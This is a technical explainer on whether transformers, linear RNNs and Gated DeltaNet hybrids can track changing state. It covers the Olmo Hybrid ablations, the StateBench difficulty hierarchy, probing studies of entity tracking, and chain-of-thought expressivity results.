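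In the light switch problem (m = 2) with up to 10 inputs, the transformer needed 549 examples when it saw only the final answers. The LSTM needed 21 and the linear RNN 27. With up to 20 inputs, the transformer didn't learn the task, while the LSTM needed 64 examples and the linear RNN 38.

The number of training examples each model needed depended heavily on their form. For addition modulo 5 with up to 20 inputs, the transformer needed about 2 million examples when it had to give the running total at each input, while the LSTM needed 80 and the linear RNN needed 10. When the models wrote out all the running totals after reading the whole input, as in a chain of thought, the transformer needed 1,700 and the LSTM needed 68,100. A transformer can look back at the input and its earlier totals, whereas a recurrent model has to store the input in its state.

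Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested whether learning one length helps a model learn others. They added up the examples needed to learn each length separately and divided by the number needed to learn all lengths together. A result above 1 means the model reuses what it has learned. Recurrent models scored well above 1 in the formats that suited them. Transformers scored around 1 or lower in every format. With a chain of thought they scored 0.28, which means that learning the lengths together took more than three times as much data as learning them separately.

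This supports Merrill's assumption about data but not his explanation of it. Addition modulo 5 is in TC0, so the transformer's difficulty here doesn't come from the TC0 limit. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute it to inductive bias, meaning the kinds of solution an architecture tends to learn. A recurrent model has to fold each input into its state immediately, which pushes it towards a single update rule that works at every length. Under the expressivity thesis, designers should worry about what an architecture can represent and much less about its bias, but on these tasks the bias seems to matter a great deal. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that it is still an open question whether the same holds for real code or conversation.

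### Is state tracking the cause?

Swapping attention for GDN changes much more than state tracking. GDN layers also contain an output gate and short convolutions that mix each token with its neighbours, and Olmo Hybrid had fewer gradient spikes during training than Olmo 3. The ablations (experiments that change one component at a time) help separate these factors. The table gives average scores on mathematics, code and question answering in bits per byte, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. The model sizes are nominal, and actual parameter counts differ somewhat between architectures.

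| Architecture | 760 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Hybrid with Mamba2 | 0.732 | 0.698 |
| Pure GDN, negative eigenvalues | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Pure GDN, no negative eigenvalues | 0.720 | 0.674 |
| Hybrid with GDN, negative eigenvalues | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| Hybrid with GDN, no negative eigenvalues | 0.714 | 0.667 |

Removing negative eigenvalues comes closest to isolating the effect of state tracking. In the synthetic tests, it badly hurt a small hybrid's state tracking on long programs. On language, it made almost no difference. The models without negative eigenvalues were very slightly better at these two sizes, so they kept all of the hybrid's advantage over the transformer. Merrill and colleagues describe this as "in potential disagreement with theory" and accept that some other benefit of GDN may explain the gains.

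They also point out that GDN without negative eigenvalues might still solve some NC1-complete problems, in which case the ablation would not remove all of its extra expressivity. That question is still open. It is also possible that models of this size don't use the ability but larger ones would. For now, the most direct test provides no evidence that tracking swaps is what makes Olmo Hybrid better.

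The Mamba2 results seem more favourable to the thesis, because Mamba stays within TC0 and the Mamba2 hybrid did worse than the GDN hybrid at every size. But GDN can also erase a chosen item from its memory, while Mamba can only fade each component, and selective erasure could help with many things besides state tracking. The Mamba2 hybrid also beat the transformer at 760 million parameters, so mixing layer types can help without any theoretical advantage on the S5 word problem.

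Other developers have adopted hybrids largely for efficiency. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* gives the aim as faster training and inference with long texts and large models, and Qwen's model card also emphasizes efficiency on very long texts. Alibaba Cloud also credits the combination of GDN and attention with better in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The title of the 2025 Kimi Linear report describes the architecture as expressive and efficient. Yet Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear both leave out negative eigenvalues. Interconnects lists Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and IBM's Granite 4 among the hybrids that use Mamba layers.

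Saving memory is reason enough to build a hybrid. By Merrill and colleagues' figures, a full attention layer stores 512 mebibytes for a text of 32,000 tokens, while a GDN layer in Olmo Hybrid stores about one. The popularity of hybrids is therefore weak evidence that state tracking is valuable.

### Which words does the hybrid predict better?

If recurrent layers help by tracking state, the gains should be largest on words that depend on a changing situation. In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) gave Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid the same texts and compared the probabilities they assigned to each actual next token. On average, the hybrid gave content words such as nouns and verbs about 3.9% more probability than the transformer, and function words such as "the" and "of" about 2.4% more. Its lead was smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones,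 and it nearly disappeared when the text repeated a long earlier phrase, which attention can copy.

Li and Merrill suggest that the hybrid keeps better track of events in a text. In their example, John gives Mary a book, and the task is to predict what Mary then grabs. "Reading glasses" is a good guess only for a reader who knows that Mary now has the book.

However, any general improvement to a model could produce a similar pattern. Li and Merrill prove that if only a few words can fill a slot, better information about the context can reduce the loss only slightly. Thousands of nouns might fit where only a few articles would, so a better model of any kind has more room to improve on nouns. The difference between content and function words remained after controlling for difficulty and word frequency. But after those controls, pronouns were among the words on which the hybrid gained least,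 even though choosing between "he" and "she" often depends on keeping track of people.

Li and Merrill also wrote artificial tests. In one, the model reads that two people have different attributes, followed by up to about a thousand tokens of filler, and is then asked which person has a certain attribute. The hybrid stayed above chance at every distance, while the transformer fell below chance at some. A similar test with pronouns also favoured the hybrid, but a test of closing brackets favoured the transformer. The TC0 argument can't explain the transformer's failure on the first test, because the facts don't change after they are stated. The model only has to find one of them again, which is closer to recall than to composing a series of updates.

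Li and Merrill present their interpretation as a hypothesis, and Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) says only that the advantage on content words "perhaps" relates to state tracking. Repeating the comparison on hybrids with and without negative eigenvalues would be a more direct test.

The method is already useful for comparing architectures. Of three models with 1 billion parameters, the transformer and the pure GDN model had similar overall loss late in training. GDN did better on content words that didn't complete a repeated phrase, but its loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher on tokens that completed a repeated run of five tokens. This means it gave the right token roughly 10 to 18% less probability. The third model, a hybrid, had the lowest loss on those content words and avoided GDN's weakness at copying.

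The results have also changed what Merrill wants from a test of state tracking. Some linear RNNs already solve the A5 word problem almost perfectly, so it is no longer much use for comparing new designs. It also has a fixed set of objects, whereas stories and programs introduce new people and variables and change the relations between them. Li and Merrill propose tests in which the state can grow in this way.

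## How well do trained models track state, and which kinds matter?

Composing shuffles of five objects may be too hard a test to represent ordinary text, where most updates are simpler than a swap. In *StateBench*, Ai2's announcement of the benchmark, Wiggers (2026) gives the example of a mystery novel in which John gives Mary the knife just before a murder. To know who has the knife, a reader needs only the latest handover.

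Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal take up this objection in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*. They suggest that easier kinds of state tracking might already explain the differences between architectures. They sort the problems into four levels, each including the easier ones.

### Four levels of difficulty

| Level | Algebraic name | Typical line of code |
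| --- | --- | --- |
| Constants | r-trivial | `let x = 4` |
| Reassignment by value | aperiodic | `x = 2` |
| Self-increment | solvable | `x = x + 5` |
| Swaps | general | `x, y = y, x` |

An update is aperiodic if repeating it eventually stops changing the state. Setting x to 2 is aperiodic because doing it a second time changes nothing. Adding 1 modulo 5 returns x to its starting value after five steps, so self-increment is periodic. Swaps are periodic too.

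The levels come from a theorem Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965. Any finite system of updates breaks down into a chain of simple parts, and how each part responds to an update depends on the state of the parts before it. There are four kinds of part: a switch that can flip only once, a memory cell that holds the last value written to it, a counter that wraps around at a prime number, and a group such as A5, where order matters and no further breakdown is possible. Each level of the hierarchy allows one more kind.

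The next table shows which levels each architecture can handle at any length, according to proofs by Petty and colleagues and others.

| Architecture | What it can track |
| --- | --- |
| Transformer, fixed precision | Constants |
| Transformer, higher precision inside attention | Constants and some reassignment |
| Transformer with idealized attention and about log n bits | Everything up to self-increment, but not swaps if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
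| GDN without negative eigenvalues | All reassignment and some self-increment |
| GDN with negative eigenvalues | All four levels |

Attention can handle reassignment by finding the most recent write to a variable, which is simple in an idealized model where a head can put all its weight on one token. Real attention spreads some weight over every token, so a large number of old writes can outweigh the latest. The order of additions doesn't matter for self-increment, so idealized attention can count how often each increment occurs, and later layers can compute the remainder. GDN handles reassignment more directly, by erasing the stored value and writing the new one.

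Yash Sarrof, Yana Veitsman and Michael Hahn had already shown in 2024 that recurrent models with diagonal update matrices and no negative eigenvalues cannot track state beyond the reassignment level. Petty and colleagues' proof that GDN covers all of that level resembles one in the 2024 work.

### Training on the task itself

StateBench derives all four levels from the same underlying problem to keep other differences between them as small as possible. It first generates a sequence that mixes swaps with assignments of new constants, then rewrites the lines that make up each swap. Suppose x has been 3 since the start, and a swap copies 8 into it from y. The reassignment version of that line is `x = 8`, the self-increment version is `x = x + 5`, and the constant version is `x = 3`. The three harder versions pass through the same states, but each line reveals less of the result. Problems have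 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables. Since rearrangements of four objects form a solvable group, only the problems with 8 or 16 variables test the hardest case.

In the first of three experiments, Petty and colleagues trained models with 275 million parameters from scratch on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000.

GDN and the hybrids were perfect or nearly perfect on the three easier levels at every length. GDN also learned swaps at the training lengths, with or without negative eigenvalues. Its accuracy on swaps held up to roughly ten times the training length with negative eigenvalues, but began to fall without them as soon as the sequences were longer than those in training.

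Transformers learned constants and reassignment at the training lengths but didn't generalize reliably to longer sequences. Those with no explicit position signals got worse as soon as sequences exceeded the training length, while those with rotary position signals, which are common in language models, kept working up to about ten times that length. Neither kind fully learned swaps, even at the training lengths.

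The theory fits the ranking of architectures better than it fits what each one learned. In theory, a transformer can track constants and GDN with negative eigenvalues can track swaps, both at any length, but the trained models learned neither solution. For GDN, a plausible cause is the build-up of small errors that Chung and colleagues measured. Yet the GDN models of Chung and colleagues lost count modulo six after about 100 updates, while those of Petty and colleagues handled 64,000 self-increments. The StateBench models were much larger, but nobody has tested whether size explains the difference.

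### How rounding can replace a negative eigenvalue

It was surprising that GDN without negative eigenvalues could track self-increments at all. Grazzi and colleagues had proved that a linear RNN of this kind cannot even track whether a light switch is on or off. Their proof assumes that the multiplications in each update are exact, however, whereas computers round. Petty and colleagues give a small example of how rounding can do the work of a negative eigenvalue. Take k = (−0.8, 0.6) and β = 1, so that GDN multiplies its state by

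I − kkᵀ = [[0.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]].

In exact arithmetic, applying this matrix twice has the same effect as applying it once, so the state can't alternate. But if the state starts at (0.12, 0.15) and every product is rounded to two decimal places, the first application gives 0.04 + 0.07 = 0.11 and 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16. The second gives 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12 and 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, the original state. If the model applies the matrix once for every flip of the switch, the state is (0.11, 0.16) after an odd number of flips and (0.12, 0.15) after an even number.

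The two states differ by 0.01 in each component, the smallest difference this number format allows. The example proves that a solution exists, but it doesn't show that the trained models found a similar one. It is also unknown whether GDN without negative eigenvalues can express everything at the self-increment level.

A linear RNN can also get around the theorem without rounding. If it applies two matrices per token, it can track the switch in exact arithmetic even if neither matrix has a negative eigenvalue. Petty and colleagues multiply [[1, 1], [0, 1]] by [[1, 0], [−1, 1]] to get a matrix that returns every state to its starting point after six steps. The position in this six-step cycle determines whether the count is odd. GDN can't use these matrices because its own are always symmetric.

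These results may explain why removing negative eigenvalues made almost no difference to language modelling in the Olmo Hybrid report's ablation. Models without negative eigenvalues could still handle reassignment and at least some self-increment. If ordinary text mostly needs those levels of state tracking, the ablation removed only an ability that the models rarely used.

### What pretraining doesn't teach

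The second experiment tested Olmo 3 7B, Olmo Hybrid and four smaller models, all trained on ordinary text and not on StateBench. The models had to pick the correct final state from five options, so guessing would score 20%.

Every model did well on constants except a transformer with 275 million parameters, which fell to chance on texts longer than those in its main pretraining run. The two 7-billion-parameter models reached only about 90% on reassignment, and all models got worse at it as the texts grew longer. Every model was at chance on swaps, whatever the length of the text.

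Olmo Hybrid's architecture can express a solution for swaps, and much smaller hybrids of the same kind learned from short programs to compose them. But Olmo Hybrid did not learn this skill from general pretraining. This is a difficulty for the expressivity thesis, which depends on training finding such a solution. Perhaps ordinary text contains too few long chains of swaps to teach the skill, but the experiment doesn't test that.

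Wording also had a large effect. Petty and colleagues wrote each problem in six formats, including code, people moving between rooms and spreadsheet instructions ("Enter 10 in cell C1"). One format imitates the long-context benchmark RULER, with lines about "special magic numbers" scattered through unrelated text. On constants, small models were nearly perfect in the RULER format but close to chance when the same problems were written as spreadsheet edits. A constants problem requires only the first value of each variable, so the gap must come from how well the models read each format. The main results use each model's best score across the six formats, so they are optimistic, which makes the failure on swaps more convincing.

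### Gathering facts at the end

Pretrained models may do badly on swaps partly because they don't update a state as they read. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, examined three older transformers, CodeLlama-13B, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-2B, without a chain of thought. Their prompts describe the contents of seven boxes, then describe objects being added, removed or moved between boxes, and end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

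If a model kept a running record of the boxes, its internal state at the last word should reveal where every object is. To test this, Tang and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations. In CodeLlama-13B, probes for the location of each mentioned object were right less than 30% of the time (chance was about 12%). Probes for whether an object was in the box named in the question were right almost 90% of the time (chance was 50%). Once the model reached the question, it gathered the relevant facts from the whole text in parallel, rather than applying the updates one after another in successive layers.

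The models handle removal by marking an object as removed from the world, regardless of which box it was in, and this shortcut causes mistakes. Tang and colleagues predicted that if the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, the models would wrongly omit it from Box 3's contents. CodeLlama-13B made this mistake in 84% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. When a text removed an object and later put it in another box, CodeLlama-13B still omitted it 62% of the time, but Llama-3.1-70B almost never did.

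The transformers that Li and colleagues trained in 2025 to compose rearrangements behaved differently, and some combined the updates over successive layers. Tang and colleagues suspect the difference arises because their own prompts name each object whenever it moves. Such prompts belong to the reassignment level, where finding the latest mention is enough. If most text works this way, a model would seldom need to learn anything more elaborate during pretraining. Tang and colleagues studied only transformers, so recurrent and hybrid models might behave differently.

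### Does real code need the harder levels?

Petty and colleagues looked for evidence in CruxEval, a benchmark of Python functions with sample inputs and their correct outputs. They unrolled the loops in each function and measured its sensitivity, the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final output. Sensitivity is low for constants and reassignment (0.08 for the median StateBench problem at both levels) because later writes erase most earlier values. It is high for self-increment (0.76) and swaps (0.75), where almost any change affects the final output.

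CruxEval functions clustered at very high and very low sensitivity, with the rest spread in between. Petty and colleagues conclude that periodic state tracking matters for understanding code. Trained models also did worse on StateBench's more sensitive swap problems.

Self-increment and swaps both score about 0.75, so the measure can't separate them. It therefore gives no particular evidence that the hardest level matters, though the paper concludes that general state tracking seems to matter for code. High sensitivity is also weak evidence of periodic updates in a short function. A function that adds 1 to its input, doubles the result and returns it has maximum sensitivity because every step affects the output, but none of its updates are periodic. The theorem that connects sensitivity to periodic updates is about how sensitivity grows over very long sequences.

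### Writing out the steps

The pretrained models in these tests had to answer immediately. Reasoning models write a chain of thought first, which is the main reply to Merrill's limit. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that a chain of thought lets transformers solve problems outside TC0.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can track any finite set of states if it writes a number of intermediate tokens proportional to the length of the input. The number of layers is fixed, but each new token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the chain of dependent steps grows with the text. To compose swaps, a model can write the arrangement after each swap, which only requires looking up the previous arrangement and the current swap in a fixed table.

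The model also has to find the right swap at each step. Attention can count positions only by averaging, so at position i it produces fractions with denominator i, and the same count gives different fractions at different positions. The proof combines each fraction with 1/i in a vector and scales the vector to length 1, which cancels the denominator and lets the model match the counts. This step assumes a slightly more flexible form of normalization than standard transformers use.

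Shorter chains appear to help much less. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length, a transformer can solve only problems that an ordinary computer could solve with a logarithmic amount of memory. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem where so few steps would help. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time.

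Long chains of thought seem hard to avoid. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer in which each attention head looks at a single token. They proved, without relying on any conjecture, that every finite-state problem either needs no chain of thought or needs one at least proportional to the input length. Among the four levels, the dividing line is between reassignment and self-increment. They also trained real transformers to decide whether the number of 1s in a string of up to 500 bits was odd. The models succeeded when they wrote out all the running results, or as few as about one in three, but not when they wrote fewer.

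A chain of thought gives up some of the parallelism that made transformers attractive, because a model must generate its tokens one at a time. Following a million updates this way takes on the order of a million successive passes through the network, whereas combining them in pairs would take twenty rounds. But a chain of thought can make the task much easier to learn, as it did for the transformers in Ebrahimi and colleagues' tests. The signals that link an object to its box also weaken as more operations follow, and Tang and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought helps by splitting the text into shorter stretches.

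Work from 2026 has reduced the number of chain-of-thought tokens a transformer needs to run general programs. Earlier proofs simulated a Turing machine, which has to move along a tape to reach each item in memory, so a program with t steps could take about t² tokens. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, including Merrill, 2026) has the transformer log every change to memory as an address and a value. To read an address, the model attends to the latest entry for it. The number of tokens per program step then grows only with the square of the logarithm of the problem's size, or with the logarithm if the program doesn't multiply or divide. For a million steps, ignoring constant factors, that means 400 million or 20 million tokens instead of a trillion. The construction needs a transformer whose width grows slowly with the length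 of the text, but adding one linear RNN layer removes that requirement.

For some tasks, adding a recurrent layer to an attention model makes the chain of thought unnecessary. In *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, Steifer (2026) considers a model that reads a string of bits, then the position of one of them, and must combine that bit with the parity of the whole string (whether the number of 1s is odd or even). A hybrid with one GDN layer and two attention layers can answer without intermediate tokens. With attention alone, the number of intermediate tokens must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the input length. A model with GDN alone fails even with unlimited intermediate tokens if its state is too small to hold the string, because the position comes after the bits and any of them could be the one it needs. Steifer assumes constant numerical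 precision but doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture.

### Frontier models on long sequences

StateBench's third experiment tested four proprietary models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-6 Luna. The models had to write the final state without being given options, so chance accuracy was close to zero. All four did well on constants and reassignment. On self-increment and swaps, their accuracy fell as inputs grew, reaching chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, or roughly 400 to 4,000 updates at StateBench's usual 15 to 25 tokens per update.

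Petty and colleagues call these reasoning models, but their paper and its appendices don't give the models' reasoning budgets or output limits, or mention whether they could run code. These details matter because a model that could run Python could solve the problem exactly with a short program. A model without tools would have to write thousands of correct steps in a row, and might hit its output limit before finishing. No scores for newer models seem to be public as of early December 2026.

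The TC0 limit can't fully explain the failures. Self-increment is in TC0, so the theory doesn't rule out solving it even without a chain of thought, yet all four models failed on it in the same range of lengths as on swaps.
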